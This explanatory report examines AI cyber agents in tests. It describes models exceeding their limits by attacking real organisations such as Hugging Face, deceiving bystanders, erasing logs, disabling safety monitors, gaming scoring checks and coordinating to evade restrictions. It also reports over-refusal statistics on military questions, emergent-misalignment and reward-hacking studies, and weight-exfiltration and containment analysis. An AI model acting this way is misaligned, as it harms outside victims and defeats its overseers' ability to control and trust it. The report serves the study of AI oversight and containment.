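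Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic supplies only to selected customers for cybersecurity work. In the worst case, the agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). It acted on the mistaken assumption that a machine inside the exercise would install the software. It invented people to vouch for the code, denied a bystander's warning that the code was malicious, and tried to erase the evidence. The project's maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no sign that anyone was harmed.

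The other two actions came from one run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 therefore misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 percent) and the other five models in none of their 44 runs. These rates are not reliable for comparing models, because AISI did not design the exercise for that and the runs were not independent. For example, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

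Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI thinks they did so because they were persistent and the task was hard. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended limits, but agents also broke the limits in runs where they had the instructions they needed. According to OpenAI, the prompt named several systems as out of scope but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI writes that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

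The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. AISI then stopped every run within an hour, which it could do because the agents were still on its own machines and none had tried to break out.

In a follow-up published on 23 October, AISI researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of what it had done so far and let it continue. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model attacked just as often when the summary said that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When asked whether an attack would do harm, the model often agreed that it would and then attacked anyway. In its reasoning, it sometimes decided that real targets were simulated but never made the opposite mistake, a pattern AISI calls motivated reasoning.

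Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the original run. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of them, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models under similar conditions. Most agents in the original exercise never reached that point, and the 83 percent applies only to an agent that has.

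### The September simulation

AISI then built a simulation in which agents could attack outside targets without touching real systems. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in it before OpenAI released the model, again without OpenAI's cyber classifiers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and the older GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked other systems.

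GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An army that relies on human approval to limit an agent therefore needs someone to read the agent's requests and be prepared to refuse them.

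The model may have detected signs that it was in a simulation, so the figures could be higher or lower than they would be in the field. The measure counts only completed attacks, so a weaker model that tried and failed would look better behaved than it was. Differences in skill could therefore explain some of the gap between GPT-6 Astra and its predecessors.

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. This and AISI's result could both be true, because a model can keep to its limits more often than its predecessor in most work and still break them more often in a hard hacking task, especially without the classifiers that OpenAI designed to block such attacks. But a military cyber agent would be used for hacking tasks.

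### No comparison with the safeguards on

Neither AISI's report on the July runs nor the published accounts of the September study describe any runs with the classifiers on, so neither study can show how much difference the classifiers made. Anthropic says leaving out its cyber safeguards is standard for cybersecurity evaluations, because these are meant to measure ability.

They also cannot show that removing safeguards made the models unruly. Switching off a classifier does not change the weights, so the models must already have had the tendency to attack outsiders, and the classifiers would have been a barrier to it. Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour immediately, but nobody has published a test of this on the same task.

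AISI also does not report removing any model's trained refusals. The models in both studies were therefore much less unrestricted than a military version might be. They had been through their developers' alignment training, and some of them still attacked strangers to finish an exercise. Trained refusals thus do not guarantee that a model will stay within its limits, but the studies do not show whether a model without them would do worse.

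The differences between models are more informative. All the models in Anthropic's replays ran under similar conditions, so the gap between 83 percent and 13 percent or less probably comes from the models themselves. An armed force that removed the classifiers from a commercial model would get whatever tendencies remained after the developer's training, and these can change a lot from one version to the next.

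### Emergent misalignment

Changing a model's weights to alter one behaviour can also alter others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

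The model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected. These answers included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

Several comparison models help to explain the result:

- **Secure code.** A model trained on similar examples without the flaws behaved normally.
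- **A stated reason.** When the user in the examples asked for flawed code for a class on computer security, the effect disappeared, although the code was the same.
- **Compliance with harmful requests.** A model trained to accept harmful requests accepted far more of them than the flawed-code model did, but it seldom gave misaligned answers to the ordinary questions.
- **A hidden trigger.** A model trained to write flawed code only when a certain phrase appeared was misaligned only when the phrase was there, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

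The third comparison is the closest to what a commander wants, and its result is fairly reassuring because it suggests that a model can become much more obedient without becoming hostile.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect, but its size varies widely. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, none of which involved code, and got misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time. Dickson (2025) trained nine open-weight models on flawed code and found that the rate rose from 0.07 percent to only 0.68 percent.

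The leading explanation is that a model learns from ordinary text to imitate many kinds of character. Training it on examples of an assistant quietly harming its user could make it more likely to act like a malicious character in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongly linked to such characters. Strengthening it made the model's answers more misaligned, and weakening it made them less so. They also found emergent misalignment in models that had never had safety training, so the narrow training does not cause it by breaking refusals.

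Soligo, Turner and colleagues offer a complementary explanation, which is that behaving badly in general is apparently easier for a model to learn than behaving badly on one subject. They found that a model can learn to give bad advice only about medicine, but that it needs extra pressure in training to keep the habit narrow.

### How easily the effect can be reversed

Wang and colleagues returned a misaligned model to normal by retraining it on a few hundred harmless examples. This takes far less work than building the model, but someone has to notice the problem while they still have the weights. It would not fix copies already running on other people's machines.

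Retraining can also hide the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. It began to misbehave in other ways too, and in one test it tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project 12 percent of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. An officer who checked such a model by chatting with it would be misled about how it behaves in those tasks.

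The same team prevented most of the spread by saying in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to cheat, but misaligned behaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. This agrees with Betley and colleagues' result when insecure code was requested for a computer security class. In both cases, the model seems to have learned less from the act itself than from what the act implied about its character.

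### Whether military training would do the same

On this evidence, training a model on military tasks is not obviously dangerous in the way that training it on flawed code is. A model that writes an attack program at an officer's request is helping its user, whereas Betley and colleagues' model betrayed its user by supplying flawed code. Military training could also state what each task is for, as the security class examples did.

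Some kinds of military training would be closer to the harmful examples. A cyber agent may have to deceive people, hide its actions and treat security rules as obstacles. If its trainers reward it only for reaching the target, it may also learn to cheat, like the model that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied. Commercial developers face that problem too, but a rushed, secret programme has fewer outsiders to catch it. The computer security class also gave the model an innocent purpose, and nobody knows whether "we are at war" would work as well as "this is for teaching".

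Most studies of emergent misalignment measure what a model says. A model that says AI should rule the world may have no tendency to copy itself to another server, and Mythos 5 showed that a model can agree that an attack is harmful and still carry it out. The results therefore don't predict how a military model would behave, but they are a reason to test its behaviour as an agent after any new training.

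### How often models refuse military questions

The Pentagon's reported request for "minimal refusal rates" responds to a real problem. EdgeRunner AI, an American company that makes military models, asked US Army veterans to write 221 realistic and common questions that an AI model was likely to refuse. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, put these questions to 31 general models and three of the company's own. The results for some of them were:

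| Model | Answered | Refused | Blank reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 1.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 12.8% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 97.3% | 0.5% |

In most of the remaining cases the model avoided the question without openly refusing. FitzGerald and colleagues think the blank replies came from filters outside the model, which a supplier could easily remove for a military customer. If so, most of what stopped these models from answering was in their weights.

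The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so the table does not show how often a soldier would encounter a refusal in everyday use. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about military doctrine, including the laws of war, and found almost no refusals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. DeepSeek R1, which answered more of the veterans' questions than any other general model in EdgeRunner's test, refused some of the ARMOR questions in nine areas of doctrine. Oddly, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Llama model declined questions about the rules for when air defence crews may fire, and a Qwen model declined questions about the law of neutrality. Refusing such questions protects nobody and could keep a soldier from learning what the law forbids.

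Training on military material did not by itself remove the refusals. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) presents a military version of gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The military version can run on an isolated computer in the field. It answered 3.0 percent of the veterans' questions, the same share as the original. Another EdgeRunner model, based on one from the French company Mistral, answered 63.7 percent. The choice of starting model apparently mattered much more than the military training.

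### What fewer refusals cost in ability

FitzGerald and colleagues then altered EdgeRunner 20B so that it refused less, and tested each altered version on military subjects and on general ones such as science and mathematics. The changes in the last two columns are averages relative to the original model's scores:

| Share of the 221 questions answered | Military tests | General tests |
|---|---|---|
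| 3.0% (original) | – | – |
| 29.6% | +0.3% | −0.8% |
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| 82.7% (most heavily altered) | −34.2% | −10.3% |

Removing the first two-thirds of the refusals did little damage to the model's abilities, but removing the rest did much more. Beyond a certain point, the model got worse at everything, including answering the questions. The heavily altered versions reasoned at the same length as before but were wrong more often.

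In the version that answered 93.1 percent of the questions, scores fell by 24 percent on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft but by only 4 percent on questions about cyber operations. The test measured knowledge, so it doesn't show how well the altered model could attack a network. Still, the small drop in cyber scores gives little reason to expect that removing refusals would leave a cyber agent too damaged to be dangerous.

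FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that an army should have a model built for it from the start, without the training that produces these refusals. Their employer sells military models, so it has an interest in that conclusion. It also keeps the veterans' questions private, so outsiders cannot freely check them. The researchers tested the full range of alterations on only one small model, and a large one might lose less. They would keep some safeguards, such as those against impersonating people or revealing personal information, and they want strong security to prevent theft of the finished model.

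### What nobody has tested in public

FitzGerald and colleagues measured whether their altered model answered questions correctly. They did not report whether it was more likely to lie, exceed its orders or resist being switched off. AISI measured that kind of behaviour, but in models that still had their trained refusals. No public study appears to have given the same agent the same long task with and without its refusals and counted how often it oversteps its limits.

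Such a test would not be especially large. If an agent went out of bounds in 10 percent of runs with its refusals and 20 percent without them, about 200 runs of each version would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Help Net Security puts the cost of a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest range at $168, so 400 runs would cost about $67,000. Access is the greater difficulty, because developers seldom let outsiders test versions of their best models that lack refusals.

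The missing experiment on classifiers is even simpler, because a tester only has to leave them on for half the runs. It would show how many attacks the classifiers stop and whether a blocked agent gives up or looks for a way around the block. The second result matters more for a military agent, because its owners may want to replace the commercial classifier with one that blocks only attacks on the wrong targets.

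A laboratory can test limits on autonomy and network access, but not contract terms, because those do not change what a model does. AISI's September study shows that written limits on an agent's task are not enough by themselves, and in July the lack of a technical barrier let agents reach real people. AISI has since decided to restrict internet access in its cyber exercises and to monitor agents while they work, so that containment does not depend on the model behaving well. It has not published a comparison of the same agents with and without these controls. An armed force could run all these comparisons on its own models, but it would probably classify the results.

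## The incidents of 2026 in which AI agents left their test environments

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had ordered the break-in, and OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. Several other companies have since reported that their agents attacked outsiders during tests. The Hugging Face case is the best documented, because OpenAI published a technical report and let outside researchers read the agents' records.

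### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a secret string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without its cyber classifiers, as AISI did in its own tests. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other.

Both barriers failed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used a shared piece of OpenAI's software as a message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days, and about 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

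About 95 percent of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had built for internal research and trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not trained either model to comply with every request.

The agents reached the internet on 8 July. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face login details that someone had left exposed online, and shared them on the board. The attack began early the next day. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access in several parts of the company's systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed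 more than 17,000 recorded events.

The agents divided up the work, with one handing out hundreds of assignments. Some looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budget and persuaded them to risk failing their own tasks in experiments that would help the rest. The agents also duplicated each other's work and sometimes got into conflicts.

Only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched joined the attack. If there were at least 20,000, no more than 6 percent used the message board. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90 percent took part. The agents that found the board were probably the ones most inclined to look for a way around the rules, so this doesn't show that every agent would have joined. It does suggest that testing agents one at a time could miss what they do as a group.

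### Why the agents attacked

Accounts of the agents' motive differ. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, and Fortune (2026) also describes them as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR thinks they mainly wanted to find out how the test's scoring program worked. They had already found a way to generate the correct flags without doing the tasks, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each flag.

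If METR is right, the agents broke into another company to get around this kind of check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have. They could have passed just by handing in the flags.

METR's account of the motive is more detailed, since it draws on about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. However, METR's team had only six days at OpenAI and left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The team caught several of Sol's mistakes, expected there were others, and warned that Sol's summaries might be too charitable to the agents. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions.

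Part of the explanation is that many of the tasks seem to be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and those 198 include 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents also became more likely to use the board the longer they worked.

OpenAI's training had made the problem worse. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and received full credit. In a later review, OpenAI found that as training went on, agents cheated in this way more often and also probed systems outside the task more often. MacDiarmid and colleagues had deliberately studied the same problem.

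There is no sign that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. But the agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the other agents.

OpenAI afterwards tested how much its ordinary safeguards would have helped. When it gave models the instructions and software that customers use for coding, they attacked systems outside their task less than 1 percent as often as they did under the plainer instructions used for research. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and they tested limits that an operator adds around a model, not the effect of removing its trained refusals. Still, a large effect from written instructions is encouraging,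 because an army could write its own. But in AISI's September study, GPT-6 Astra occasionally attacked outside systems even when its instructions ruled this out.

### Missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as having missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The main ones were:

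- **26 May, 46 days before the attack.** Agents in training got onto the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have.
- **27 June, 14 days before.** A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym, but decided that they did not need to stop the test.
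- **5 July, six days before.** After the shared software crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt it and closed the gaps they knew about. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July agents were back on the internet.

The people leading the response on 5 July did not realise that the agents had been communicating with each other, or why that mattered. They treated the incident as an ordinary security fault and repaired it, but the agents still had the same impossible tasks and soon found another way out.

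OpenAI now has software that reads agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble. The company says this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI expanded the system after learning what to look for. Agents can also weaken safety monitoring. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety monitors* reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its agents had done this during internal coding tasks.

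### How the attack ended

At about 1:30 a.m. UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main organisers of the attack. METR does not know why, but it suspects that an outside process ended their runs, because the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so the runs were not ended in order to stop it. On 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

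Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack because of a different attack. On 19 July, other agents taking ExploitGym broke into more of OpenAI's own research systems and set off an alarm. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face login details in files the agents had stored, and on 20 July the two companies worked out that they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, the companies might have taken much longer to make the connection.

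Even on 19 July, staff responded slowly compared with how fast the agents acted. The alarm went off at 12:03 p.m. UTC, and staff began stopping the runs at 5:37 p.m. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials, and took over more machines. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and got in by using material that earlier agents had left behind.

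### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic, Meta and Google have also acknowledged incidents. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026), all three traced theirs to test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents had got around restrictions.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one for internal use, and reports that malicious software published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. By October, Anthropic had counted at least four cases.

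Meta confirmed in August that one of its models, reportedly Muse Spark 1.1, had broken into another company's systems and changed something there. Meta said Irregular, the outside firm running the test, had mistakenly given the model internet access. Meta has not named the affected company or said what the model changed.

A configuration mistake explains how these agents could reach outsiders, but not why they attacked them. An agent that believes it is in an exercise may mistake a real company for part of it, as Mythos 5 sometimes did in AISI's tests. That error is different from knowingly going outside the exercise, and perhaps more forgivable, but the company suffers the same damage.

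### More than 100 organisations

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began a broad review of what its models had done, and by late September it had alerted more than 100 organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Tom's Guide notes that OpenAI was contacting anyone whose security controls its models may have bypassed or whose website they may have affected, so the total is not a count of serious break-ins. It adds that some agents had only used public wiki pages as message boards, leaving others to clean up the pages.

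The Australian government was one of the victims. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until 10 September. OpenAI has apologised.

OpenAI did not disclose every case itself. Reuters revealed in early September that agents had hijacked a German wiki forum (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents*). In October the security company Asymmetric Security reported that agents linked to OpenAI had reached private test versions of live government websites, and that agents had erased records of their hacking attempts or made the records inaccessible.

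That last finding is more worrying than what METR saw in July, because agents that erase their tracks on someone else's website make it harder for people to investigate, whatever their reason. About 7 percent of the agents in METR's records had falsified parts of their own logs, but only in small, obvious tests, and their reasoning was always about fooling the scoring program, not people.

On 15 October India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, said that AI models under test had broken into Indian organisations and read confidential records. It did not name the organisations or the developers. According to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026), none of the victims had noticed the break-ins, and CERT-In learned of each one from the AI companies.

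The latest case began on 20 October, when about 40 agents searched the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for administrators' passwords and private test records. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) reports that a company called Trajectory Labs was running the agents and that they used Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch AI could not confirm which model they used.

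Trajectory Labs had wanted to see what the agents would do with an impossible task, so it asked them for official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. The agents hacked and posed as staff, though nobody had told them to do either. After the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents recognised the copy and got back to the real one.

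Epoch AI responded by giving the agents a way to contact its staff. In three hours, the agents sent 487 messages and made more than 36,000 requests to a decoy Epoch AI had set up. The experiment reproduced one element of the Hugging Face attack, an impossible task given to a persistent agent, and got a similar result, apparently with another developer's model.

### How long it took people to find out

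| Incident | Date | Who noticed | Developer knew after | Victim or government knew after | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | Unclear | At most 84 days | 84 days | Unclear |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 9 days from the start, 7 from the end | Hugging Face found the attack itself by 13 July, but learned who was responsible only on 20 July | Most runs ended on 12 July for unknown reasons; Hugging Face locked out the rest |
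| OpenAI's own systems | 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Same day | OpenAI was the victim | Staff began ending the runs 5.5 hours after the alarm |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Unclear | At most 4 months | Unclear; Anthropic told the public 3 to 4 months after the earliest case | Unclear |
| Epoch AI (run by Trajectory Labs) | 20 October | Epoch AI | Unclear | Epoch AI found it; the press reported it 27 days later | Epoch AI cut off direct access, but agents tried other routes |

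In the Hugging Face case, nearly all the delay came before OpenAI knew what had happened, and it told the victim the same day it found out. A rule requiring developers to report incidents quickly would therefore have made little difference, unless it also made them watch their agents more closely. In the Medicare case, it is unclear how much of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew.

The table probably makes detection look better than it is. Hugging Face and Epoch AI, which noticed, are technology organisations that know a lot about AI agents, while the Indian organisations did not notice. An incident that neither the developer nor the victim noticed would not be in the table.

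### Whether any model got loose

No public account describes a model's weights leaving the developer's systems, or a copy running where the developer could not stop it, so none of these incidents was a release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sent commands to outside machines and left small programs there to carry them out. The models themselves kept running on OpenAI's servers, and the agents stopped when their runs ended on 12 July.

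OpenAI's report mentions no loss of weights but does not expressly rule it out, and METR's investigation did not cover the extent of the security breach. The agents of 19 July had wide access to OpenAI's research systems, and the report does not specify whether they could have reached any weights. Moving them would have been a much bigger task than anything the agents are known to have done. The largest file whose size OpenAI gives is 731 megabytes, and a 500-gigabyte model is almost 700 times as big.

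The agents also had no obvious reason to copy themselves, because a copy on another company's computer would not have helped them pass the test. Internet access might have helped, and they worked hard to get it. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had a better reason to make copies, because they had to keep a service running.

Ending one agent's run does not necessarily end its project, because other agents can continue it. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger computing budget, which then took over as an organiser. Other agents arranged for information to reach the board after they had stopped running. OpenAI erased the first board on 6 July, and agents had built new ones by the evening of 8 July. None of this would have worked if OpenAI had stopped launching agents, so it is not survival in the sense that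 the release scenario requires.

OpenAI also had some trouble shutting down the research model on its own computers, even with the whole company working on the problem. It reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work with that family of models and restricted access to the weights. It then found one more version still in use and shut it down on 29 July, nine days after tracing the attack.

### Company tests and military tests

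A military laboratory could avoid some of these failures. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach shared services that did. An air-gapped network would have no such services to exploit, and it would be harder to leave a test online by mistake, as happened at Anthropic, Meta and Google. Armed forces already have isolated networks, guards and staff with security clearances. They may also be more willing than a company to stop a test when an alarm goes off, though perhaps not when they are under orders to move fast.

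The isolation would help most during testing. Once a cyber agent was operating on outside networks, it could act on any tendency to go out of bounds that the tests had missed.

These incidents became public because Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, Reuters found the German forum, and Epoch AI published its own account. Secrecy would prevent much of this disclosure if a military agent escaped. The victim might be a foreign company or government, and the army responsible, like Stuxnet's makers, could not warn it without revealing the weapon.

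Incidents involving a military system would also be harder for outsiders to investigate. According to The Decoder, METR argues that independent researchers should investigate the causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs are to blame, work that could take weeks or months. OpenAI gave METR access to staff and unedited records, but METR still could not answer some important questions. A defence ministry could appoint investigators with security clearances, but it would choose them itself, and the public would have to trust its account of what they found.

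The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* reports that on 16 October three American government bodies, including the NSA, published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents during training and testing. One is to send any network traffic that agents need through a monitored gateway. A Senate bill introduced on 29 September would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report security incidents within 72 hours if they pose an acute risk to national security. But the California court found that Anthropic can't see how the military uses its model, and a supplier in that position would have little to report about what happens after delivery.

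The greatest difficulty may be that a military cyber agent's job is to probe strangers' servers. When a company's agent does this, something has clearly gone wrong, and a monitor can raise an alarm. The three agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant "uninstructed actions" that get around the limits their operator has set. That definition works well for a coding assistant, but if an officer orders an agent to find a way into an enemy's power company and it goes through a hospital's network to get there, it is hard to say whether the action was uninstructed. A monitor would need a precise list of permitted targets, and someone would have to keep it up to date during a war.

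A military would also find its mistakes harder to explain. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. A government that found another state's cyber agent in its power grid would have much less reason to believe it was there by accident.

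## Engineering studies of keeping a system in and shutting it down once out

Engineers know much more about keeping an AI system's weights contained than about removing copies that have got out, because no one is known to have had to track down a released system. The evidence on removal comes from calculations, campaigns against ordinary malware and a few theoretical studies.

### Five levels of security for weights

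*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, is the usual yardstick for protecting a model from thieves. It lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should usually stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
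| 2 | A professional with no special interest in this target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or a disloyal employee | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading intelligence service | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues recommended that developers keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access and limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. For level 5 they wanted completely isolated networks, and they thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach that level.

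Assessments put AI developers well below level 5. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced protections at roughly level 3, designed to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. *AI 2027*, a forecast published the month before, projected that a leading company would still be at level 2 in early 2026. Neither is an independent audit, and both predate the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's own agents broke into its research systems, which suggests that a company's defences can be weak against an attacker already inside.

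No armed force has publicly rated its networks on this scale. Classified networks are better guarded than most companies' networks, but the EternalBlue exploit was still stolen from the NSA. A military cyber agent would also attract the most capable thieves, so an armed force needs level 5 more than most companies do.

The weights are only as safe as the least careful organisation that holds a copy. If a defence ministry runs a supplier's model at security level 5 and the supplier keeps its own copy at security level 3, a rival's spies will try to steal the supplier's copy.

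### What crosses an air gap

An air gap keeps a model from escaping over the internet, but the model is useful only if people bring it information and take its answers away, and each exchange is a possible way out.

Updates are the largest regular delivery to an isolated network. A new version of a model may be a 500-gigabyte file, so staff get used to seeing large drives come in, and someone has to make sure those drives leave empty. An update can also bring in hidden code, as an update to Ukrainian tax software did with NotPetya.

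Insiders can carry out whatever they can copy. Edward Snowden took a large number of secret documents from the NSA in 2013, even though secrecy was central to the agency's work. Disabling the ports that accept drives makes this kind of theft harder.

The system's own outputs are too small to carry its weights. A model that wrote a million words a day, about six megabytes, and used them all to encode its weights would take 228 years to send out a 500-gigabyte file. The output could easily hold a harmful program, though, since Stuxnet was only half a megabyte. An analyst could carry such a program across the gap by asking an isolated model for software and installing it on a connected computer. A model could also persuade an insider to take a storage drive out, much as the agents in the Hugging Face attack persuaded each other to take risks.

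Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have shown that malware can leak data from isolated computers through light, sound and radio noise, if a receiver is close enough. Such leaks are a serious problem for protecting secrets, but not much of one for containing large models. At 4,000 bits a second, one of the faster rates the researchers reported, a password would leak in a fraction of a second, but a 500-gigabyte model would take about 32 years.

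### What a copy needs in order to run

Storing each weight in four bits costs some accuracy but makes models much smaller. A model with one trillion weights then takes up 500 gigabytes, and one with 30 billion takes up 15. The figures for power below are rough:

| | 1 trillion weights | 30 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size at 4 bits per weight | 500 GB | 15 GB |
| Time to send at 1 gigabit a second | 67 minutes | 2 minutes |
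| Time to send at 1 megabit a second | 46 days | 33 hours |
| Hardware to run it | A server with eight 80 GB data-centre chips | One good graphics card with 24 GB |
| Power | About 10 kilowatts | Under 1 kilowatt |

Limiting outgoing data therefore protects large models much better than small ones. If the machines holding the weights can send out only one megabit a second, guards have more than six weeks to notice someone copying the trillion-weight model, but only a day and a half for the smaller one. Anthropic included an early version of such a limit in its 2025 protections, though this kind of limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

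Hosting the larger model secretly would be difficult. An eight-chip server costs as much as a house and draws as much power as several houses, so its owner will probably notice if somebody else is using it. Some large models run faster by using only part of their weights for each token, but they still need all the weights in memory. If the 15 to 20 million data-centre chips that Guan and colleagues counted were all in groups of eight, about two million servers could run the larger model, most of them owned by companies that defenders could contact.

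The smaller model is more difficult to remove because it could run on many gaming computers, whose owners are harder to reach and rarely check what their graphics cards are doing.

### Whether defenders can outpace the copying

Suppose each running copy makes new copies at a rate of b a day, and defenders remove copies at a rate of d a day. If the rates stay constant, the number of copies after t days is

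N(t) = N₀ × e^((b − d)t)

where N₀ is the number at the start. The copies multiply if b is larger than d and die out if d is larger than b. The numbers that follow are only illustrations, because nobody has measured either rate for a released AI system.

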